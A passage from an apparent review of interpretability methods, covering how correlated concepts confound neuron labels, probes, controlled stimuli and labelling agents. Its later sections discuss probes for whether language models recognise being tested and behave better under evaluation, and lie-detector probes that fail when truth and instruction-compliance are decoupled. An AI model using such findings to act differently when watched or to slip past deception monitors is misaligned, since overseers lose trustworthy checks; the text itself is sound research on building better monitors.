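The first premise is true by definition. The second is hard to deny, because researchers have already recorded the unit's activity on the probing data and don't need a label to predict it. Labels help them predict how a model will behave after deployment, decide which part to edit, and build monitors. A monitor for lying, for instance, is useful only if it works on lies unlike those in its training data.

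The third premise matters most, and whether it holds depends on how the explanation is used. Suppose a unit is on for exactly the images with a train, and someone has labelled it "tracks". The label is wrong on every image that shows only one of the two and right on all others, so its error rate equals the share of these discordant images. In the 1,000 photographs from the worked example, that is 2%. In a collection where half the photographs show toy trains on carpets, it is 50%. In photographs from a railway company that always show both or neither, it is zero, so the choice of label makes no difference.

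Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic objection to demanding a unique explanation. On this view, an explanation is good if it helps people predict the model, control it or make decisions, and several explanations can do this equally well. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, and physicists use both. In the dispute over subspace illusions, defenders of one method argued in part that people can still use its explanations to predict and control the model, even if they misdescribe its mechanism. Méloux and colleagues also suggest that the wish for a single explanation may partly reflect a human preference for closure.

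The objection works for mechanics, where no experiment could favour one formulation over the other, so a physicist loses nothing by leaving the matter open. But "train" and "tracks" make the same predictions only while trains and tracks keep occurring together, and such a regularity can end. In Dretske's example, a ringing doorbell indicates that somebody is at the door in a neighbourhood where only people ring doorbells. If people start making doorbells out of nuts, and squirrels begin to ring them, a ringing bell no longer indicates this, although the bell works as before.

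Prediction and control are reasonable standards, but success on the probing data is weak evidence that an explanation will meet them when conditions change. If conditions might change, someone who cares only about usefulness has the same reason as a realist to find out which label is correct. Editing a network can itself change the conditions, since switching off a supposed "tracks" unit produces activations in which the usual relation between trains and tracks may no longer hold.

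The pragmatic objection weakens the argument's conclusion. People may not need to choose between two explanations if they can find an action that is acceptable under either. An operator who does not know whether a unit detects trains or tracks could run a separate detector for each and send a human every photograph on which the two detectors disagree. The operator would need to know that both explanations remain possible, but not which is true.

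### Choosing the concepts

Before running any of these tests, researchers have to decide which concepts to consider and what they mean. Earlier physiologists had studied the frog's eye with small spots of light, and sorted its fibres by whether they responded to light going on, going off or both. Lettvin and colleagues argued that laws found in this way "may be true and yet, in a sense, be misleading". They showed the frog things it might eat or flee from, as well as geometrical shapes, and these stimuli made it possible to arrive at categories such as edges and convexity.

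Naming the units was also a choice. Improbable Research's *Other-name calling by scientists* (2014) quotes a 1964 paper on the rabbit's eye in which Barlow, Hill and Levick agreed closely with the ideas of Lettvin and colleagues but were not happy with the names Lettvin's group gave its units.

Some researchers conclude that the choice of concepts is a subjective step that no statistical method can replace. A score can be used to rank the candidates, but not to decide whether "train" should include toys. That decision affects even the number of discordant inputs. Ten of the 1,000 photographs show a train without tracks. If six of those trains are toys and we decide that toys are not trains, these six photographs move to the "neither" group, and the number of discordant photographs falls from 20 to 14. The IoU of "train" for a unit that is also on for toys falls from 1 to 0.97, although the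 unit has not changed.

This subjectivity is limited, because once the definitions are set, the result of a test doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The unit is on for the toy trains under either definition, and other people can use a written definition to label the same photographs and check whether they agree.

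## How labels change when the probing data change

The label researchers give a unit can depend on which photographs they show the network, even when they agree on what counts as a train. Neuroscientists had the same problem when studying the human brain, and their work is a good guide to how much correlation is enough to cause it.

### Scene areas in the brain

Several areas of the brain respond more strongly to pictures of places than to pictures of single objects. By 2015 there were three main accounts of what these areas represent: simple image statistics, the distance to things in the scene, and the kinds of object in it. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, compared all three using brain scans of four people who had each viewed 1,386 photographs of natural scenes. They described every photograph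 in three ways:

- Fourier power, which measures how much coarse and fine detail an image has at each orientation.
- Distance, a human judgement of how far away the main content was, in five steps from about two feet to over 100.
- Object category, a set of 19 labels such as "sky" and "vehicle".

For each small volume of brain tissue, they fitted a linear regression to the responses to 1,260 photographs and used it to predict the responses to the other 126. All three descriptions predicted the scene areas well. To find out whether they explained the same part of the response, Lescroart and colleagues compared models with and without each one. The unique contribution of object category, for example, is

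(variance explained by all three) − (variance explained by Fourier power and distance together).

Most of the explained variance was common to object category, Fourier power and distance. Object category made a small unique contribution, and the other two made none. Object category also predicted slightly better in two of the three areas, but Lescroart and colleagues concluded that there was no good basis for preferring any one account.

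The correlations responsible for this were fairly low, averaging 0.11 in absolute value between features from different descriptions. But some of the features that excite scene areas most were more strongly correlated. "Sky", for instance, had a correlation of 0.39 with one of the far distance steps and 0.27 with fine horizontal detail.

Lescroart and colleagues checked this explanation by simulating brain responses to the same photographs. When the simulated tissue responded to a largely random mix of features, the analysis could tell the three descriptions apart. When it responded to the mix estimated from real scene areas, the descriptions again shared most of the variance. So whether probing data are too correlated to explain a unit can depend on the unit.

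Later work has not settled what the scene areas represent. Lescroart (2019), in *Human Scene-selective Areas Represent the Orientation of and Distance to Large Surfaces*, compared a model of three-dimensional structure with a model of two-dimensional image features and favoured three-dimensional structure. Shafer-Skelton, Brady and Serences (2026), in *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model*, used 300 photographs in which the two kinds of feature were only weakly related, and found that the two-dimensional model predicted all three areas better. The three-dimensional models made no significant unique contribution.

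One possible reason for the reversal is that Lescroart and Gallant used moving videos in 2019 but computed their two-dimensional features from still frames. Movement in a video varies with depth, so the three-dimensional model may have predicted brain responses to motion, which the two-dimensional features left out. Shafer-Skelton and colleagues add that the brain may encode surfaces partly through orientation and detail, in which case the two accounts conflict less than they seem to.

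### One neuron, several datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a similar dependence. They labelled neurons in BERT's final layer by looking for a pattern in the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

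Someone using any one of these datasets would have found a clear label, but across four datasets the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of ten sentences. They also both found one in 82% of the lists for random directions in activation space, so a clear pattern doesn't show that a neuron is special.

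Bolukbasi and colleagues gave three causes, and correlated concepts as such were not among them. Each dataset covers a narrow slice of language and occupies its own region of activation space. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten most extreme sentences in any direction tend to resemble one another. Annotators also sometimes see patterns that aren't there. The narrowness of the datasets is closely related to aliasing, though. If all the sentences that strongly activate a neuron in one dataset are questions about songs, any other property those questions share will also fit the neuron, and it may take a different dataset to separate the two explanations.

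Some directions did keep part of their meaning across datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each band. Within a single dataset, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed a steady trend in the same direction in all four datasets. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four, but most of the regularities in one dataset did not hold in all the others.

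Image networks have the same problem. In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on one network that classifies places. They took the probing data from two of the collections that make up Broden: ADE20k, with 19,733 images, and Pascal, with 10,103. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels. These are some of their examples, with the IoU of each label:

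| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 386 | autobus (0.07) | bus (0.20) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |
| 446 | pool table (0.19) | TV (0.09) |

Neuron 239 might respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this possibility by scoring neurons on the label from the other dataset, and the scores were usually below the threshold of 0.04. Low scores don't rule this out, because IoU depends on how common a concept is in the dataset. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. If horses are similarly rare in ADE20k, "horse" would score low there even for a neuron that responds to every horse and every pool table.

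They also trained linear probes for 32 concepts on each dataset. The probes worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two directions found for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing probing data that resemble the network's training data. This makes the labels more relevant to the inputs the network was built for, but it does not remove aliasing, because concepts that always occur together in the training data will also occur together in the probing data.

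### High accuracy without the intended concept

When two probes for one concept point in different directions, at least one of them must be picking up something besides the concept. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how far a probe can get without the concept at all. They used activations from ResNet-50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For a concept such as "horse", they proceeded as follows:

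1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with a horse and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses, and collect 50 that it mistakes for horse images.
3. Train a new probe to tell these 50 mistakes from other images without horses.
4. Test both probes on fresh images, half of which contain a horse.

The new probe was trained without any horse images, but probes of this kind classified the fresh images with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two directions for each concept were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Ordinary probes therefore seem to rely heavily on features that horse images share with the mistakes. These features may include more than scenery, since a probe might misclassify a cow in a field because of the cow's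 shape as well as the grass.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues replaced the backgrounds of the test images with random ones to isolate the effect of scenery. The accuracy of ordinary probes fell from 83% to 55%. The background probably accounts for most of this drop, because the accuracy of probes trained to mark where the object is, rather than just report its presence, fell only from 63% to 59% on the same images. If the strange look of the composite images had disturbed the network's response to the object, the accuracy of these probes would probably have fallen further too.

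For each of the 148 concepts, the ordinary probe could classify every training image correctly, but so could many other directions, because the layer has many more activations than there were training images. Testing on new images rules out some of these directions, but if the new images come from the same source, a direction that detects pasture will still find most of the horses. Similarly, a probe for whether a language model recognises that it is being tested may respond to the format of the prompt instead.

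Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher had already studied this kind of substitution in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (2023), using images in which they controlled the correlation. They worked with concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts and then classify the input from those predictions alone. They trained one to report which of six solid shapes appeared in computer-generated scenes. In one training set, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) were always present or absent together. On test images where the shapes varied independently, the model was right about the torus 99.5% of the time and about the icosphere 43.1% of the time. It had apparently learned to detect the torus and to report an icosphere whenever it found a torus.

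A short calculation supports this reading. Suppose that the two outputs always agree, as they did in the training labels. On every discordant image, exactly one of them is then right. If both are right on all other images, their accuracies must add up to

1 + (share of test images that are not discordant).

Heidemann and colleagues repeated the experiment for all 15 pairs of shapes, and the two accuracies always added up to between 1.43 and 1.46, regardless of which shape the model learned. For some pairs, the model learned one shape and ignored the other. For cube and sphere, the result was in between, with accuracies of 0.66 and 0.78. The model usually learned shapes with distinctive features, such as the torus and the cone, over the others.

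The problem can arise even when the correlation is imperfect. At a correlation of 0.94, the same as between "train" and "tracks" in the 1,000 photographs, a network trained to detect only icospheres was right on 72% of the independent test images. Giving the discordant images 14 times as much weight in training raised accuracy to 81%.

An ordinary test set would not have revealed the problem, because it has the same correlations as the training data. Heidemann and colleagues therefore recommend reporting accuracy separately on discordant inputs, or removing the concept from the image to see whether the prediction changes. After they edited the bill out of one bird photograph, a model still predicted the bill's colour, length and shape with high confidence. Removing a concept from a network's activations is harder, because doing so tends to remove correlated concepts too.

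### What the scoring rule can distinguish

*Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) divides the reading of a neuron into the inputs a researcher shows the model and the arithmetic that turns the resulting activations into a statement about each neuron. Different arithmetic can produce a different label from the same inputs.

The label tests of Oikarinen and colleagues examined this arithmetic. Deleting half of a concept's labels imitates a concept that is too narrow for the unit, and doubling them at random imitates one that is too broad. To pass, a score had to fall by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of units in both tests. These are some of the results:

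| Score | Units whose score fell after deleting labels | Units whose score fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Precision | 46% | 100% |
| F1 (combines precision and recall) | 94% | 100% |
| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | 96% | 99% |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% |
| Correlation | 99% | 100% |

The last four scores and IoU are the five that passed. Recall and precision are the two one-sided measures from the pet example. Recall is the share of active inputs that have the concept. It is computed only over inputs that activate the unit, so a train unit gets a perfect score for "vehicle". Precision is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the unit. It is computed only over inputs with the concept, so the same unit also gets a perfect score for "red train".

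Accuracy and AUROC take all inputs into account, but they can fail when the concept is rare. Suppose a unit is on for ten of 10,000 inputs and the concept is present in exactly those ten. After deleting five of the ten labels, the IoU is 0.5, but accuracy is still 0.9995 and AUROC 0.9998. Both decreases are too small to count. If the probing data had only 20 inputs, including the same ten, accuracy would drop to 0.75. Whether accuracy can separate a concept from a narrower one therefore depends partly on the probing data.

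The choice of inputs can also make a good metric fail. Correlation passed Oikarinen and colleagues' test when they calculated it on inputs drawn at random. It failed when half of the inputs were those that activated the unit most, because it fell for only 60% of units after they added labels. OpenAI used this kind of mixture to score GPT-4's explanations of neurons in GPT-2. Oversampling strong activations makes correlation behave more like recall, which does not penalize labels that are too broad.

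Oikarinen and colleagues got nearly the same results when they replaced concepts with real broader categories as when they randomly deleted or added labels. They also tested the scores on neurons whose function was already known, such as those in the output layer of a classifier. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones, with 0.88 out of a possible 1, compared with 0.81 for IoU and 0.67 for recall.

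They consider passing necessary but not sufficient. Both tests create many discordant inputs, whereas nearly aliased concepts have only a few.

### Many neurons for one concept

The same problem appears in reverse when researchers start with a concept and look for the neurons that represent it. They often use a sparse probe, which is a linear probe limited to a few neurons. The training objective usually includes an L1 penalty, proportional to |w₁| + |w₂| + …, where wᵢ is the weight on neuron i. This penalty pushes most of the weights to exactly zero.

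Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the best prediction requires a total weight of 1. The probe could use weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or ½ and ½. All three give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, so nothing in the data favours either neuron. If the activations are almost the same, the neuron the probe selects depends on chance variation in the sample. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, would favour an even split.

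Gao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a tiny share of a language model's neurons could predict when it would hallucinate, or give an answer unsupported by facts. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues checked how unique such neurons are. They worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 neurons of the relevant type, and three sets of questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedicine) and NQ-Open (web searches). Their sparse probes used four to ten neurons for each set and detected hallucination better than chance on all three, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.97.

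| | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Those with a correlation above 0.7 with an unselected neuron | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Average overlap between selections after resampling the data | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Those that an L2 probe also ranked near the top | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Overlap here is the IoU of two sets of neurons, so two sets of ten that share six would score 0.43. Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute that the probe did not select.

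Changing the questions altered the selection further. The selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, while those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. A probe trained on NQ-Open still reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the signal is real and partly shared between subjects, but spread over groups of correlated neurons, of which each probe uses only a few. They tested only two closely related models, and their cut-offs for overlap and correlation are rules of thumb.

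The label "hallucination" is open to doubt. Cavus and colleagues asked the model each question ten times and kept only the questions it got right every time or never. They counted refusals as wrong answers, although a model that refuses to answer is not hallucinating. "Hallucinates" and "does not know the answer" therefore had practically the same labels in their data, and their probes could have detected either.

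Gao and colleagues also claimed that the neurons help cause hallucination, and Cavus and colleagues found some support for this. Switching off nine selected neurons lowered the share of correct answers on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Switching off the close substitutes might have had the same effect as switching off the selected neurons, but Cavus and colleagues did not test this.

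## Controlled stimuli that separate correlated concepts

When the probing data contain few inputs on which two concepts disagree, the direct remedy is to add more. Controlled stimuli are test inputs that a researcher builds or selects so that chosen concepts vary independently. In the train example, a toy train on a carpet fills the empty "only train" cell, and a railway line with no train fills the empty "only tracks" cell. The magnets in the frog experiments served the same purpose.

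### Four designs

The most thorough design is full crossing, in which the researcher collects equally many inputs for every combination of the concepts. Suppose a new set of 1,000 photographs has 250 in each of the four cells, and the unit is still on for exactly the images with a train. The wrong labels now fit much worse than before:

| Candidate | IoU, original 1,000 images | IoU, crossed 1,000 images |
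|---|---|---|
| train | 1 | 1 |
| train or tracks | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| train and tracks | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| tracks | 0.90 | 0.33 |

Crossing the two concepts raises the number of discordant photographs from 20 to 500. Even if a noisier unit agreed with "train" on only 275 of them, a split that uneven would be unlikely from coin tosses (two-sided p = 0.03). Crossing also helps with rarely active units. For the unit that is on for 10% of images with a train and 1% of those without, "tracks" tied with or beat "train" in 39% of the original samples. With 250 photographs in each cell, this would almost never happen.

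The same design works for graded activations. Let m be the unit's average activation in a cell. The effect of each concept is the difference it makes, averaged over the presence and absence of the other:

train effect = ½[m(both) − m(only tracks)] + ½[m(only train) − m(neither)]

tracks effect = ½[m(both) − m(only train)] + ½[m(only tracks) − m(neither)]

The two effects add up to m(both) − m(neither). Fully aliased data provide only these two averages, so they determine the sum of the effects but not how much of it is due to trains. Adding the other two cells makes it possible to separate the effects and to detect interactions, such as a unit that responds only when both concepts are present. However, the number of cells doubles with each added concept, so ten concepts need 1,024 cells.

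Matching takes less work. The researcher picks a nuisance variable, a property that is of no interest but might affect the unit, and selects inputs so that this variable has the same distribution with and without the concept. A difference in activation then can't come from the matched variable, although it can still come from any other. Matching works well for a variable like text length, which varies a lot within both groups, but badly for concepts that are nearly aliased. To match the original 1,000 photographs on tracks, the researcher would pair each photograph of a train with one that has no train but agrees with it about tracks. Only 20 such pairs exist, because each uses up one of the 20 discordant photographs. If the concepts were fully aliased, there would be no pairs at all.

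A third option is a test set that reverses the correlation, so that every photograph shows either a train without tracks or tracks without a train. If a supposed train detector actually responds to tracks, its AUROC will fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0. But "train" and "no tracks" have identical labels in the reversed set, so a unit that activates whenever tracks are missing would get a perfect score. The reversed set is therefore informative only alongside the original data, since the two together cover all four combinations of train and tracks being present or absent.

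In the fourth design, the rival explanations determine the inputs. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial Stimuli*, wanted to know which of several image networks best predicts how people recognise objects. Networks trained on the same task mostly agree on ordinary images, even if they use different cues. A network might, for example, tell pets from wild animals by the camera, because owners photograph pets with phones and professionals photograph wild animals with better equipment. Golan and colleagues therefore generated images on which two networks disagree. For networks A and B and the digits 7 and 3, an image x gets the score

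min{ p_A(7 | x), 1 − p_A(3 | x), p_B(3 | x), 1 − p_B(7 | x) },

where p_A(7 | x) is the probability that network A assigns to a 7 being present. The score is high only if A detects a 7 and no 3 while B detects a 3 and no 7. Starting from random noise, a program adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the score, and the image counts as controversial if it reaches 0.75.

Whatever a person sees in such an image, at least one of the two networks is wrong about it. Often both were wrong because the image didn't look like any digit. Thirty people rated 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary digits. The network that best predicted their ratings had learned what each digit looks like, rather than only how to tell digits apart. But the other participants' average ratings predicted each person's ratings better than any of the nine networks did.

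To use this method on a unit, a researcher would treat each candidate label as a model of the unit and look for inputs on which the labels disagree. This is practical only for a short list of labels. Golan and colleagues acknowledge that covering every pair of models becomes difficult as the number of models grows, and the 1,197 labels that Network Dissection compares with each unit would form more than 700,000 pairs. The search can also fail, because two models that respond identically to every image have no controversial images.

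### Agents that choose the test images

Choosing discordant inputs by hand is slow, so some researchers use an agent, a language model that writes and runs short programs, reads the results and picks the next experiment. Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced one called MAIA in 2024, and *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA agent to label units. The agent's instructions list tools for retrieving the images that activate the unit most, generating new images from a description, editing existing ones, and measuring the unit's activation on the results. The agent must choose a label after 25 rounds. If the top images all show trains on tracks, such an agent can generate an image of a train on a carpet and measure whether the unit still activates.

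Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, added a check on the agent's conclusion. Their agent, SAIA, studies a model's output score for an object instead of an internal unit, but the logic is the same:

1. The agent experiments until it reaches a conclusion, for instance that a model detects teddy bears mainly in educational settings.
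2. A separate copy of the language model describes images of teddy bears in educational settings, which should score high, and images of teddy bears elsewhere, which should score low.
3. An image generator produces these images, and the model under study scores them.
4. If the two groups are not far enough apart, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

In the teddy bear case, "educational setting" and "child playing" had been correlated in the earlier images. The later images that scored highest showed a child interacting with the bear, so the agent could revise its explanation.

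Li and colleagues tested SAIA on simulated models that they had designed to rely on particular attributes. Ten of these models depended on two attributes. Five required both attributes, for example a bench that was both wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both in four of those models. The other five required only one of the two, and SAIA found both in only one model. A MAIA-style agent without the checking stage never found both.

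Li and colleagues suspect that the agent stops once it has found one attribute. Its check may not catch the mistake if it leaves out one of the four cells. For example, if a detector responds to benches that are wooden or on a beach, and the agent compares wooden benches with metal benches in parks, the scores separate perfectly and "wooden" looks correct. Only a metal bench on a beach would show that the explanation is incomplete, and nothing prompts the agent to generate one.

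The agent's results also depend on its image generator and language model. Li and colleagues note that poor generated images limit the results for rare concepts, and that the language model's priors may lead to confirmation bias. SAIA did worse, for example, on simulated models that favoured unusual combinations of objects and people. The image generator may also have been trained on photographs in which trains and tracks appear together, and so may add tracks when prompted for a train without them. Researchers should therefore label the generated images for both concepts before relying on them.

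Cost is another constraint. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports spending about $65 on MAIA descriptions for 100 neurons of ResNet-50 and $116 for 100 neurons of another image network. After the first run, about 10 of the ResNet-50 neurons and about 20 of the others had no description. *LINE* uses a more fixed procedure, in which a text-to-image model generates images of each proposed concept and the network's activations on those images guide the next proposal.

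### Does the model recognise a test?

A language model that can tell when it is being tested might behave better during tests than in real use, so researchers want to know whether models represent this distinction. They usually train a linear probe to distinguish benchmark questions (items from standardised tests for AI models) from ordinary users' requests. But benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, often with lettered answer options, whereas users write freely. Context (test or real use) and format are so closely correlated in these training data that it is almost impossible to separate their effects on the probe.

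Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, crossed the two, using the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The prompts for the four cells came from these sources:

| | Evaluation | Deployment (real use) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | requests from ShareGPT that another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as benchmark questions |
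| Free-form | opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations | requests from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with a chatbot |

Devbunova first trained a probe in the usual way, on the benchmark questions and the original ShareGPT requests. The benchmark questions were much longer, with a median of 248 characters against 113. To match them, Devbunova sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew equally many ShareGPT requests from each band, which left 1,076 prompts of each kind. A second probe learned from all four cells. These are the percentages of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation, using activations from layer 24:

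| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | ShareGPT requests | Reformatted ShareGPT requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| trained the usual way | 98.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.5 |
| trained on crossed data | 98.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

The usual probe detects almost nothing but format. It classified user requests as evaluation once they looked like benchmark questions, and it missed every evaluation prompt that didn't. The results were nearly the same at the other layers. Devbunova also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout, and the probe classified almost none of these as evaluation. So neither the tone nor the machine rewriting explains the 94.5%.

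### Context or source?

The second probe seems to have learned context, but it could reach the same accuracy by recognising anything that sets ShareGPT requests apart, such as their topics. Both deployment cells come from ShareGPT and neither evaluation cell does, so "part of an evaluation" and "not from ShareGPT" are perfectly correlated. The held-out test prompts come from the same sources, so they can't separate the two explanations.

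Other differences also correlate with context. In benchmark format, DeepSeek-V3 wrote all the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts. Evaluation prompts also tend to be shorter within each format, because the reformatting added some length and the MuTual lines are short. The length difference in benchmark format is slight, so length alone probably can't explain accuracy this high, but a probe could combine it with other cues.

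The MuTual result is especially hard to explain as recognition of a test. Devbunova used only the opening line of each dialogue and calls this an approximation of the original task. A single line of conversation gives a model little reason to think it is being tested, yet the probe classified all of these lines as evaluation. Recognition of the source would explain this more easily.

Devbunova also ran both probes on AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests written to test model safety. A probe for evaluation context should flag these prompts, but neither probe flagged any of the 920. This would happen if the probes respond only to the sources in their training data, but also if they do detect evaluation context and the model represents these requests as real, so the result is at most suggestive.

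Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused Devbunova's prompts on a wide range of open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. They describe the crossed training as recovering a genuine context signal, but they did not test whether the signal is context or source. Some evidence comes from probes they trained on a different set of contrasting prompts and applied to Devbunova's. In ten Gemma models, these probes reached an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.75 at the best layer and between 0.46 and 0.60 on average across layers. The best-layer figures are inflated because the layer was picked afterwards. A context signal that carries over to new sources therefore seems weak in these models, although the comparison is loose because the models and the type of probe differ from Devbunova's.

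They also measured individual sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-1B. One feature had an average activation of 12.3 on the original benchmark questions, about 1.6 on reformatted user requests and 0.04 on the MuTual lines. It separates real benchmark questions from imitations in the same format, but it does not respond to evaluation prompts in general. A probe could classify all four cells correctly by combining such a feature with another that detects MuTual lines, without using any representation of being tested.

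Nayan and colleagues give another argument that the signal is more than format. On another set of questions, a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after the prompts were rewritten, while the model's own accuracy at telling tests from real use fell from 58% to 34%. But these rewrites add the same passage to every prompt, so any shortcut that separated the two classes before is still there. The probe's success therefore does not show which property it detects.

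A better design would have each source supply both contexts. One could collect exam questions that real users had pasted into a chatbot and user requests that somebody had turned into test items, then have the same model rewrite all of them. An easier check is to train the probe on some sources and test it on others. For now, Devbunova's experiment rules out context as the explanation of the usual probe, but both context and source remain possible explanations of the crossed probe.

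### What lie detectors detect

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to build lie detectors for language models. The model receives the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and a probe learns to tell the resulting activations apart. In this data, the intention to deceive always occurs together with an instruction to deceive, so the data can't show which of the two the probe detects. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, statements, layer and token selection. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the choice of statements for 2.5%.

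*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) examines what such detectors respond to by having models play characters with false beliefs. It defines a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, so a model playing a flat-earther lies when it says that the Earth is flat. Five of the 15 characters were from real life (such as an astrologer), five from fiction (such as a Harry Potter wizard) and five from history (such as an astronomer who puts the Earth at the centre of the universe). Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, truthfully as an assistant and falsely in character, giving 8,916 responses in total.

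In these data, truth is perfectly correlated with the system prompt, the instructions that precede the conversation. Every true answer follows "You are a helpful assistant", and every false one follows a description of a character. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore made two more versions, one in which true and false answers both follow the character's prompt and one in which both follow the assistant's, so that each kind of answer appears with each prompt.

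The second version reverses two other correlations. For an assistant, the true answer is usually both the more probable one and the one that complies with its instructions. For a flat-earther it is neither. To study such concepts separately, von Klinski and colleagues built three more test sets in which truth runs against one of them:

- Likelihood: the model first goes through a quiz in which wrong answers earn points. After that, the false answer to the next question is always the more probable one.
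- Persona belief: the system prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with this. The true answer contradicts Nora's belief.
- Instruction compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the rule, and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

They tested a new detector and eight earlier ones, one of them in two versions. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where 0.5 is chance and 0 means the detector ranks every false answer as more truthful than every true one.

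| Contrast in the training data | Original prompts | Both after character prompt | Both after assistant prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| the same, in chat format | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
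| instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| role-play with a motive to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| true and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| yes or no to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
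| yes or no to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the earlier detectors do well on the original prompts, but each of them falls below chance on at least one of the last three tests. Compliance is the most common problem. For instance, the "Did you lie?" detector is almost perfect after the assistant prompt, when the true answer is also the obedient one, but worse than chance when both answers follow the character's prompt.

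The model would never have given the true answer after the character's prompt, but this probably doesn't fully explain why detectors fail there. The assistant column also contains answers that the model would not have given, and seven of the nine earlier probes did better there than after the character's prompt.

The detector based on "Are you being deceptive?" shows why a reversed test set isn't enough by itself. Its compliance score of 0.96 is the best among the earlier detectors. But where truth and obedience go together, it scores only 0.20 (on the original prompts) and 0.09 (after the assistant prompt). It probably ranks disobedient answers above obedient ones, whether or not they are true.

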